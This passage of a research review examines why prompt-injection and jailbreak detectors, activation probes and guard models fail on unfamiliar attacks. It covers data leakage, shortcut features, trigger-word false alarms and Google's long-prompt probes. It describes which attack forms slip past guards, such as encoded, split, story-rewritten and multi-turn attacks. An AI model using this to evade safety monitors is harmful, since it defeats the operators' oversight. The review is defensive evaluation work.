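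Tests on dated prompts also mix up exposure with changes in the attacks. The fixed detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed more jailbreaks over the months, and a guard with contaminated training data could show the same decline. Testing a second guard with a later cutoff would help separate these explanations. If both guards do worse on the newer prompts, those prompts are probably harder, but if only the older guard does, exposure or missing coverage is more likely.

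Each of these tests becomes less useful once its prompts are public, so the work of building one must be repeated each round. Even a new test doesn't change while it runs, and attackers who adapt their prompts to a particular guard generally succeed more often than static tests suggest.

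## Do repeated prompts or unfamiliar attacks cause the gap?

Classifiers usually score higher on a random split than on held-out attacks, for which there are two explanations that people often merge. One is duplicate recall: the classifier saw nearly the same prompt in training and repeats the answer it learned. The other is unfamiliarity: the held-out attacks require something the classifier couldn't learn from the training data. If recall causes the gap, the random-split score is inflated, and removing near-duplicates before splitting would correct it. If unfamiliarity causes the gap, the random-split score may be accurate for known kinds of attack, and removing duplicates would barely change it. The developer would have to collect new kinds of attack to close the gap.

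### What each explanation predicts

Recall can inflate a score only so far. Let d be the share of test prompts that have a near-duplicate in training. Then:

inflation = d × (accuracy with a near-duplicate − accuracy without one)

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the inflation is at most d times the error rate on prompts without a near-duplicate. For a random split of AdvBench, d was at least 0.71 under the looser similarity threshold. At 0.71, a classifier that is right on 95% of prompts without a near-duplicate would gain at most 3.6 points from recall, while one that is right on 70% could gain 21. Recall helps only on prompts the classifier would otherwise get wrong, so a dataset can be full of near-duplicates without raising the score much. This may be why leakage had such a large effect in Shulman's simulated drone recordings, where even the best possible classifier would be right only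 about 65% of the time on a new recording.

The explanations also predict different results when the training data change. Removing near-duplicates of the test prompts should lower the random-split score sharply if the classifier relies on memorized prompts, and hardly at all if it doesn't. Adding a few examples of the held-out attacks, worded differently from the test prompts, should raise the score on those attacks a lot if the classifier was only unfamiliar with that kind of attack, but only a little if it needs near-copies of the test prompts.

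This assumes that a scenario is broader than a group of near-duplicates. If each scenario is a single request, and deduplication keeps one wording of each, a random split of the remaining prompts is already a split by scenario.

### Akhi's 24 extra examples

The best evidence on unfamiliarity comes from Akhi's ablation study, which changed one part of the training at a time. The classifier scored 75.5% on the held-out test after training on all 4,212 prompts, 72.0% with half of them and 76.2% with a quarter. Model size made no consistent difference either. The smallest version of DeBERTa-v3 averaged 80.4%, the next 73.2% and the largest of the three 75.5%, but the two smaller models had standard deviations of more than 10 points across random seeds, so their order is unreliable.

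Training this classifier on more prompts of known types evidently doesn't help it recognise the withheld types. Neither result is relevant to recall, because the withheld attacks had no near-duplicates in training. Repeating the experiment on the random split would have been informative, since a quarter of the data contains fewer near-duplicates of each test prompt.

Adding examples of the withheld types had a much larger effect. For this experiment, Akhi tested on obfuscated and split attacks plus 418 harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% with none of these attacks in training to 96.5% with 24 of them (15 obfuscated and 9 split). Adding 48 or 120 gave no further gain.

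That gain could still have come from recall of components seen in the added examples. The obfuscated prompts combine six lead-in phrases with five encodings, and the split prompts combine four connectors with five pairs of variable names. If all combinations are equally common and the 24 added examples are drawn at random, at most about 1% of the other attacks share no component with any of them. Akhi therefore ran a stricter version, which drew the 24 from attacks built with some of the components and tested only on attacks built entirely from the others, about 147 per seed.

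Accuracy in this version rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, compared with 97.2% on attacks that reused the components. It started higher than 66.7% mainly because attacks make up less of this test. The classifier caught every attack, so all its errors were false alarms, on about 3% of the harmless prompts. The instruction hidden inside an attack could still recur in another encoding, but the same sentence looks completely different as text in base64 and in hexadecimal. Recall of templates is therefore a poor explanation for the gain.

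To test what the classifier learned from the 24 examples, Akhi also wrote 200 prompts in structures that don't appear in the dataset, such as binary code, URL encoding and instructions split across JSON fields. Half contain a malicious instruction and half a harmless one.

| Prompts in new structures | Correct without the 24 examples | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
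| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

The classifier seems to have generalised to new encodings only if we look just at the malicious rows, because it also flagged more than 90% of the harmless encoded prompts. Every encoded prompt in its training data was an attack, so it had learned to treat encoding as a sign of an attack. The extra examples lowered its accuracy over all 200 prompts from 72% to 60%. The earlier tests couldn't reveal this problem because none of their harmless prompts were encoded or split. The 24 examples made the form of the attacks familiar but didn't teach the classifier to judge the request itself.

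Akhi's results also allow a rough estimate of how much recall contributes to the gap. On familiar types of prompt with new wording, the classifier caught every attack and passed about 92% of the harmless prompts. If 48% of the prompts were malicious, as in the training pool, its accuracy would be about 96%. Including the withheld types at the same balance lowers accuracy to about 80%.

Of the 20 points between the random split's 100% and this 80%, about 4 come from new wording and 16 from new types of attack. Recall of repeated prompts explains at most 4 points, and perhaps fewer, because the new harmless instructions may be harder. The 16 points depend on Akhi's choice to draw 60% of the test's attacks from withheld types.

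### Copies that stay in training when a dataset is held out

Some duplicates make the gap smaller because they leak more when a whole dataset is held out, which is meant to be the stricter test, than when the split is random. In Fomin's data, 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, have exact copies in other datasets. When Fomin holds out a dataset, these prompts always have a copy in the training data. Under five-fold cross-validation with random folds, a prompt with one copy has it in the training data only about 80% of the time.

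Fomin writes that holding out a dataset eliminates this leakage, but it does so only for copies within the same dataset. Fomin also expects that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap. This is probably right, because the AUC under random folds is already 0.996 and would barely change, while the held-out score would lose some of its easiest correct answers. If the probe gets all the copied prompts right, its held-out accuracy is 79.7% on the rest, compared with 81.8% on everything. The effect is small, but it rules out exact copies across datasets as the cause of the gap.

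Near-duplicates within a dataset could still contribute to the gap, since random folds put them in both the training and test sets, while holding out the whole dataset keeps them together. Fomin found that prompts resemble others in their own dataset more than those in other datasets, with an average text similarity of 0.635 against 0.545. Many rewordings of the same requests within a dataset would produce this difference, but so would a distinctive subject or format.

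A further test by Fomin helps separate the explanations. Fomin held out a whole category at a time instead of a single dataset. When both collections of plain harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, were held out, accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when one of the two stayed in training. Exact copies can't explain the drop because the audit found no malicious prompts copied across datasets. Close paraphrases could explain at most about half of it. Narendra counted 15% of AdvBench prompts and 10% of HarmBench prompts as paraphrases, or about 13% of the two sets together. Even if the probe got all of these right with the other set in training and wrong without it, that would account for only about 13 of the 26.5 points. The rest must come from a looser likeness, such as similar topics or the same blunt phrasing.

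For jailbreaks and indirect injections, by contrast, holding out the whole category lowered the score by only about one point more than holding out single datasets. The other datasets in those categories apparently helped little. An attack can be unfamiliar even when the probe was trained on other datasets of the same nominal type.

### Checking a guard's training data for overlap

Developers can also search a guard's training data for prompts that resemble a benchmark, remove them and retrain. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a guard that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. They used embeddings to find the most similar training example for each benchmark example. At most 0.3% of the examples in each benchmark had a user instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more to one in the training data. Tool descriptions overlapped more. In one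 benchmark, R-Judge, about a quarter of the examples with tool descriptions had a match that close.

They then removed every training example with a tool that matched a benchmark tool above 0.90. They trained a second guard on the remaining 2,814 of 3,000 examples, with the same settings. Its accuracy rose on three of four benchmarks and fell on the fourth, TS-Bench-Harm, from 73.8% to 71.4%. The average rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. If the first guard had relied on recalling the removed tools, the average should have fallen.

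This is weak evidence against recall. Zheng and colleagues trained each version only once, so changes of two or three points may be due to chance. They also left many similar tools in the data. About 99% of TS-Bench-Dojo examples had a tool match of at least 0.80 in the original training data, but only 15% had one of at least 0.90. A similarity of 0.80 may mean only that two tools do the same job, as any two calendar tools would.

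The search method also affects how many near-duplicates are found. In *TAP*, Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes, to decide whether to answer or refuse. They held out 144 HarmBench requests from training, which used 2,851 unsafe prompts. A filter that compared the first 60 characters found no overlap. Comparing embeddings then revealed two near-duplicates with similarity above 0.90. Both were requests for passages from a novel, and the training set had the same request for another book in the series. Two more prompts scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and 113 of the 144 scored below 0.65.

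The model refused all 144 requests, and the two near-duplicates can account for at most 1.4 percentage points of that rate. The evidence conflicts on how much the model gained from training on other HarmBench requests. When Preeti and colleagues replaced all the HarmBench prompts in training with about 500 from AdvBench, the share of HarmBench requests refused fell from nearly 100% to 3% for one design and zero for another. In a different experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 800 unsafe prompts from AdvBench alone refused all 144. Preeti and colleagues attribute such differences to how many kinds of unsafe prompt the training set covers. However, both sets came from AdvBench, so model size or training method may matter more.

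Finding little overlap between training data and one benchmark doesn't rule out overlap with another. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a corpus of safety training data overlapped with 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and 3 of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with similar but harmless ones. But it overlapped with 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, and 185 of those were exact copies. The study dropped the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting its results.

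A test can also be familiar even when it doesn't overlap with the training data. *Not Safe for All* (2026), on safety filters for image generators, keeps each prompt and its five dialect paraphrases on the same side of the train-test split and finds almost no shared wording between the two sides. Its classifier still does well, which the paper attributes to a true separation between safe and unsafe concepts. The lack of shared wording makes verbatim recall unlikely, but the training and test prompts cover the same 20 safety categories. The test requests are therefore new but of familiar kinds, so we would also expect a high score if unfamiliar attacks cause the gap.

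### How much each explanation accounts for

The evidence favors unfamiliarity over repeated prompts as an explanation for missed attacks. In Akhi's data, a few examples of the missing attack types restored detection even when they shared no template parts with the test, while four times as much data on the known types did not. But the size of the effect depends on what is unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues trained one guard on two sources of risk, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, and another on eight sources, using the same number of examples. On the six sources that only the second guard had seen, the first guard's accuracy was 74.9% and the second's was 76.8%, compared with 49.6% for the model before training.

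This difference is probably small because their labels depend on the agent's action. Sending a password to a stranger is unsafe whether the instruction came from a user or a web page, so a guard can recognise the action without knowing the source. But encoding changes the text that Akhi's classifier judges. Holding out a type of attack should lower the score most when that type changes the evidence the classifier uses.

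Recalling duplicates can raise scores, as it did with Roth's copied rows and with the reworded test questions that Yang and colleagues used in training. But where the safety data allow an upper limit on this effect, the limit is low. It is about 4 points in Akhi's test and 1.4 in the check by Preeti and colleagues, and a random split could have added at most 0.02 to the F1 that Shire and Kim report. These limits all come from classifiers that do very well on familiar kinds of prompt, so recall had little room to raise their scores. Recall could account for much more of the gap on a harder task or with a weaker classifier, and none of these studies measures it directly.

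### An experiment to separate them

A study could measure the two causes directly by comparing three splits of one dataset. The random split leaves near-duplicates of the test prompts in training. The deduplicated split removes them but keeps other prompts from the same scenarios, and the held-out scenario split removes those too. The fall in score from random to deduplicated measures the effect of recalling repeated prompts, and the fall from deduplicated to held-out measures the effect of unfamiliar scenarios. If the scores were 99%, 97% and 75%, recall would account for 2 points of the gap and unfamiliarity for 22, but if the middle score were 77%, recall would account for 22 points and unfamiliarity for 2.

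The three training sets need the same size and the same share of harmful prompts. Deduplication changes both, as *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) shows for programs that classify malware from pictures of its code. Removing near-duplicates eliminated 58% of one dataset's images and cut the training set from about 11,400 to 4,757. The smaller training set alone could lower the score. That study compares three splits, including a control, and adds measures that give every class equal weight. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the researchers redrew their training data twice with the same split sizes and class proportions and left the outside test sets unchanged. The three-way experiment could likewise keep one set of test prompts and change only the training data, so that no split has an easier test.

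Fixed test prompts would also make a small recall effect easier to detect. If two scores come from separate tests and each has a margin of error of 2 points, their difference has a margin of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, which is too wide to detect a 2-point effect. Comparing two classifiers prompt by prompt on the same test usually gives a narrower margin. The researchers would still need many scenarios and several random seeds.

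The threshold for near-duplicates also matters, because a model can learn from similar texts that fall below it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) examines tests of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The researchers removed all groups of texts with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the model. When the data still contained a less similar version of a text, the test wrongly reported at least 92% of the time that the text itself was there. The deduplicated split therefore needs several thresholds. If the score keeps falling as the threshold gets stricter, part of the apparent familiarity with a scenario is recall of distant rewordings.

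Finally, the test needs harmless prompts in the same forms as the attacks. Without them, a classifier that flags everything encoded would score well on the deduplicated split and badly on the held-out one, and the difference could be mistaken for knowledge of the attack. Akhi's dataset would suit a small version of the experiment because its templates are known and its classifier takes little compute to train. It would first need harmless encoded and split prompts in both the training and test data.

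## What the classifiers learn in place of harm, and whether training can correct it

Akhi's classifier flagged harmless encoded prompts because every encoded prompt in its training data was an attack. Activation probes can pick up similar cues from the way people phrase requests. For *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven open-weight language models. For each probe, they used one harmful and one harmless dataset, took at most 500 prompts from each dataset, and held back a random 20% of the prompts for testing.

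Some of the probes were then tested on other datasets. These probes were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven language models. For HarmBench and AdvBench, accuracy is the share of harmful prompts the probe classified as harmful, and for Dolly it is the share of harmless prompts the probe classified as harmless.

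| Harmful training data | Random split | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

A probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Grammatical form may be one reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands, so a probe can separate the two datasets partly by telling questions from commands. AdvBench and many HarmBench prompts are commands, so this cue would mark them as harmless.

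Training on one harmful and one harmless source is an extreme case, because any difference between the two sources predicts the label. Fomin also used the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but trained a probe on many more datasets. It caught 44.6% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, which were both held out of training. If we weight those two benchmarks as Fomin did, Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught roughly 36% after training on BeaverTailsEval and 12% after training on ForbiddenQuestions. More sources seem to help, but the choice of a single source made a bigger difference.

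### Making a bread

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short word sequences without using a language model. These scored between 84% and 100% on the random splits, with most above 95%. A classifier can therefore do well on these splits using vocabulary alone. The probes may still rely on something else, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

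A more direct test kept the form of each prompt but used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the altered prompts, depending on the language model and the datasets. They also flagged most of them when logistic regression or a small neural network replaced the support vector machine. Using a different layer of the language model didn't remove the drop on unfamiliar datasets.

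GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, and the probes flagged at most 17% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. That is plausible, but recall of training prompts could also contribute to the result. The altered prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so many of them were probably near-duplicates of a harmful training prompt with the opposite label. Rewording would remove that resemblance too. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would also have been useful, because a probe that labels every reworded prompt harmless would do just as well on this test.

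Single words also affected the probes, which had false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on harmless prompts from XSTest such as "How to kill a Python process".

The language models themselves did much better. Three of them answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. The models may have seen these public datasets in pretraining, and the study doesn't report their answers on the altered prompts, which would have been a harder test. Still, it seems likely that the models can recognise most of the harmful requests, and that the probes' training failed to pick out the relevant information.

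### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts inside the probe. This is hard with ordinary activations because a single value often responds to several unrelated things, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or garbled characters.

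Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features and retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention score compares the weights that a feature gets:

retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset removed ÷ weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on all the datasets. Removing a single dataset usually leaves the weight near 2.0, but removing one particular dataset lowers it to 0.6. The feature's retention is then 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3, so most of its weight depends on that dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

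By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) are shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. On Gemma-3-27B, the share at 0.5 is 44%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a developer who checked only that ratio would have taken them for good signs of an attack. One of them keeps only 3% of its weight when Fomin removes a single dataset, Jayavibhav.

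A feature with low retention may still be related to harm. Six of the shortcuts depend on Mosscap, which supplies almost all the password-extraction attacks in the collection, so a feature that detected such attacks correctly would also lose weight without Mosscap. But every Mosscap prompt is malicious and has the same system prompt about guarding a secret password, so the probe could learn to flag the system prompt instead of the attack, and retention would be low in that case too.

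Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Any good representation would distinguish emails, tool outputs and chat messages, because they are different kinds of text, so this accuracy alone doesn't show that the malicious-prompt probe relies on the source. But the probe does partly rely on it, since 9.2% of its weight lies along the 16 directions that best identify the source, against 0.4% for 16 random directions.

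The most direct test was to remove the 14 shortcut features, which should have improved performance on held-out datasets if those features were causing the errors there. The average AUC on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin thinks other features compensated, and therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between random and held-out scores. The result doesn't rule that out either, because many similar features remained. Of the 200 features with the largest weights, about 86 (43%) are shortcuts at the same cut-off.

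### Position and trigger words

Fine-tuned defences learn surface cues too. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a language model to follow its user's instruction and ignore instructions planted in the accompanying data. Planted instructions often come late in a prompt, so a model could learn to ignore whatever comes late.

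To test this, they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Mistral with the SecAlign defence failed to answer the first question 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6% of the time. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%, while the undefended model failed about 2–3% of the time on both. Any reply without a recognisable answer counted as a failure, whether it was a refusal, garbled or unfinished. When given five questions per prompt, the undefended model kept answering, but the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

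The results for Llama 3 look just as bad but are harder to interpret. With StruQ, Llama 3 failed to answer the second question 90% of the time. But the second question was in a separate field labelled as input, which both methods train models to treat as data, so the developers may have intended the model to ignore a question there. The Mistral prompts had both questions in the same message, so the Mistral results are better evidence of a shortcut.

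Li and colleagues also tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, such as "override". They then removed those words and tested again. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each guard flagged.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
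| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing trigger words from the same prompts lowered Lakera Guard's false-positive rate by only about 11 points. The first two columns differ by about 49 points, but they use different prompts, so something else about the prompts must explain most of that difference. For ProtectAI v2, the words account for 30 points of the 40-point difference. ProtectAI v2 also caught all of Akhi's obfuscated attacks, so a guard can do well on one dataset's attacks while relying heavily on suspicious vocabulary.

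The evidence that the defences also fail on unfamiliar topics is weaker. Average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell by 9 to 19 points after fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of subjects in the training data. But they made no comparison with familiar subjects, so fine-tuning may have made the models worse at answering questions in general.

### Seven fixes that left the gap open

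If a probe relies on signs of the source dataset, one remedy is to make those signs less useful in training. Fomin tried seven versions of this, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. Some are standard domain-generalization methods, which had shown little advantage over ordinary training in earlier tests on images.

| Fix | How it works | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|---|
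| Adversarial training | Trains the probe's representation so that a second classifier can't name the source | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Gives prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | Uses the square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Weighting by category | Balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
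| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Zeroing shortcuts (Gemma) | Sets 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gaps of 16 to 25 points that Fomin found on four of the datasets. The original probe already used a form of class balancing, so that attempt was hardly new. The averages also combine large gains and large losses. Subspace projection raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose attacks are hidden in tool output.

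The data limits what such methods can do. Each of the 11 single-label datasets contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so removing all information about which of them a prompt came from would also remove all information about its label. Deleting the directions that identify the source lowered accuracy, while deleting random directions barely changed it, which suggests that information about source and harm overlaps in the activations. A better remedy might be to collect harmless prompts in the style of each attack dataset, so that style no longer predicts the label.

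### Asking for a classification first

Language models do well when asked directly whether a prompt is harmful, so a probe might do better if it took its reading just after such a question. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe takes its reading at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the added text, so the user gets the same reply as before, with almost no extra computation.

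They tested this on three language models with 13 datasets, holding out one dataset at a time. For each of the nine datasets with malicious prompts, they measured how well the probe ranked those prompts above a shared pool of harmless ones. The table gives the average change in AUC, in points, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
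| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

The gain for Llama is less than half the 8.4-point gap that Fomin found on the same model, although the two studies used different prompt sets. Qwen gained the least, perhaps because its probe already performed well.

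The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones. The labels mattered more when the threshold allowed only 1% of harmless prompts to raise an alarm, as an operator might require. At that threshold, the Llama probe detected an average of 31% of attacks without added text, 22% with A and B, and 51% with the real labels, the best result of any instruction.

The higher AUC doesn't show that the instruction makes the probe detect harm, and David and Fomin don't claim it does. The harmless pool draws on ordinary chat and instructions, so a higher AUC is little evidence that the probe does better on harmless prompts that look like attacks. The result also depends on the type of probe. For a Llama probe that combines activations from the whole prompt, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised AUC from 92.8% to 95.3%, but the fact about the ocean alone raised it to 94.4%.

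### Google's probes and very long prompts

A developer who knows how deployment will differ from the training data can design the probe for that difference. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on some kinds of prompt and kept others only for testing.

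| Used in training, with different prompts for testing | Used only for testing |
|---|---|
| Short attack requests | Attack requests inside very long prompts |
| Short ordinary prompts | Very long ordinary prompts |
| Short harmless questions about security | Known jailbreaks applied to attack requests |
| Conversations that turn into attacks, and similar ones that stay harmless | Attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories |

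The long prompts surround a request with whole code repositories, and the ordinary ones average over 900,000 tokens. Of 2,147 long attack prompts, 1,711 (80%) repeated a request from the short training data. The researchers removed these, so the remaining 436 test new requests as well as a new format.

A basic linear probe averages its score over all tokens. A 50-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes about 0.006% of that average, so the probe can easily miss it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but one trained on short prompts had much the same problem. The new design, a rolling attention probe, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a short harmful passage.

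| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
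| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both better designs and varied training data to generalise broadly. For long prompts, either alone was enough. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well as the new design, but made training 22 times as expensive. Some versions of the new design that used only the highest-scoring token caught every long attack but also flagged up to 82% of long ordinary prompts.

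The new design hardly helped with the stories, and the probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. This makes sense if the windows mainly help when a plainly worded request is buried in other text. A story changes the wording of the request itself, so the probe has to detect wording that wasn't in its training data. The probe may miss attacks over several turns because it had too little data, since the listed training set has 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones.

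Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of the stories and conversations than the probes did, but it flagged 14.1% of short harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the rolling attention probe. A combined system used the probe for clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. Its overall error was lower than that of either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google drew on these probes for the ones it now runs on Gemini, but the researchers say the probes don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

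### Teaching a guard what harmless text looks like

Changing the training data can remove a shortcut if developers know which one to target. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guards that judge a chatbot's replies. In two public training sets, replies that contain a refusal are almost always labeled "harmless". Guards trained on these sets learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, even when the rest of the reply is harmful. Guards trained on a more varied set of safe replies were much less prone to this error. The result fits the idea that the data caused the shortcut, but because the guards themselves differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

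Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by suppressing a small number of internal components associated with the shortcut. This cut the resulting errors by about 79% and left ordinary performance mostly unchanged. Fomin also removed shortcut features, but this had no such effect. One difference is that Feng and colleagues targeted one known shortcut, which they could test by changing a single phrase in a reply. Fomin removed a mixture of features without knowing whether any caused errors on the held-out datasets.

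The obvious remedy for false alarms is to also train on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, which Shire and Kim did for detectors of prompt injection. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had curated in a similar way, with no measurable loss on the main test set. But false alarms remained common on harmless security prompts from public collections, and neither adding more curated prompts nor changing the threshold solved the problem.

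The detectors had apparently learned the features of the curated look-alikes, just as Akhi's classifier had learned those of the added attacks. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training on harmless prompts from the public collections would close the gap. If it did, they would need prompts from another source to find out whether the detectors had learned to recognise harmless security questions in general or only those in the collections.

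## What should count as one scenario

To test whether a guard has learned about harm or only about one collection of prompts, a developer has to hold out some prompts from training, and the score depends on which ones. For example, an attack on an email assistant might hide the instruction "forward the inbox to this address" in an incoming message. The developer could keep only exact copies of that prompt on the same side of the split, or all prompts that use the same email, or every attack hidden in text the assistant reads. The table lists the options from narrowest to widest.

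| Unit kept on one side | In the email example | What the training data can still share with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Copies of the same prompt | The same prompt with one word changed |
| Near-duplicate cluster | Versions that differ by a few characters or words | Paraphrases and translations |
| Template or seed request | All prompts made from the same email, or from the same hidden instruction | The dataset's format and style |
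| Source dataset | Every prompt in one collection of email attacks | Other collections of hidden instructions |
| Attack category | Every instruction hidden in emails, code or tool output | Other kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks |

Developers who follow the template row still have a choice to make when prompts have more than one reusable part. BIPIA, one of the datasets Fomin used, places attack instructions in emails, code and tables, so each prompt has two such parts. Suppose a dataset combines ten emails with ten instructions to make 100 prompts. If prompts that share either part have to stay together, all 100 form a single group and the dataset can't be split. The developer can instead hold out two emails and two instructions, train on the 64 prompts that use none of them, test on the four that pair a held-out email with a held-out instruction, and discard the other 32. Akhi's stricter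 test of the 24 extra examples worked in much the same way.

### Holding out datasets or whole categories

Fomin compared the last two units in the table. Holding out a whole category at a time lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points and pooled AUC by 2.8 points compared with holding out one dataset at a time. The categories differed greatly.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the category held out |
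|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The 26.5-point drop on harmful requests lowers overall accuracy by less than half a point because those requests make up only about 1% of the prompts. The harmless datasets count for much more in the average, and their false-positive rate rose from 5.8% to 9.5%.

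The small overall change for indirect injections also combines larger changes in individual datasets. Accuracy on LLMail, the set of email attacks, rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets, BIPIA and InjecAgent, were removed from the training data. If the category's accuracy is weighted by dataset size, accuracy on those two together must have fallen by about seven points. Fomin suggests that training on them had interfered with the probe's detection of LLMail attacks. Alternatively, the new probe may have flagged more prompts in general, which would raise its accuracy on LLMail because every prompt there is an attack.

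Differences of about a point in this table mean little. The table gives an accuracy of 62.3% on indirect injections, but the main results for single datasets imply about 68%, so the comparison apparently used a slightly different set-up.

A category isn't a very natural unit either. With single datasets held out, the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks but classified only 63.1% of BIPIA correctly, and Fomin reports that accuracy varied more within categories than between them. Accuracy on one held-out dataset is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on another, even in the same category. Results also depend on the language model, as a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

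### When two datasets are really one

Datasets with different names can belong to the same scenario. Fomin merged Gandalf and Mosscap, two datasets from the security company Lakera that have the same goal and system prompt. Holding out only Gandalf's 114 prompts would have left 10,000 Mosscap prompts in training, so the probe could have detected Gandalf's attacks by recognising the shared system prompt.

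Holding out Mosscap alone might also have made the test too easy, even with only 114 related prompts left in training. Akhi's classifier needed just 24 examples to detect the attack types it had been missing. Goehausen and Sousa list three parts of one benchmark, GenTel-Bench, as separate datasets. If their leave-one-dataset-out test also treats them separately, holding out one part leaves the other two in training.

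### How to build the groups

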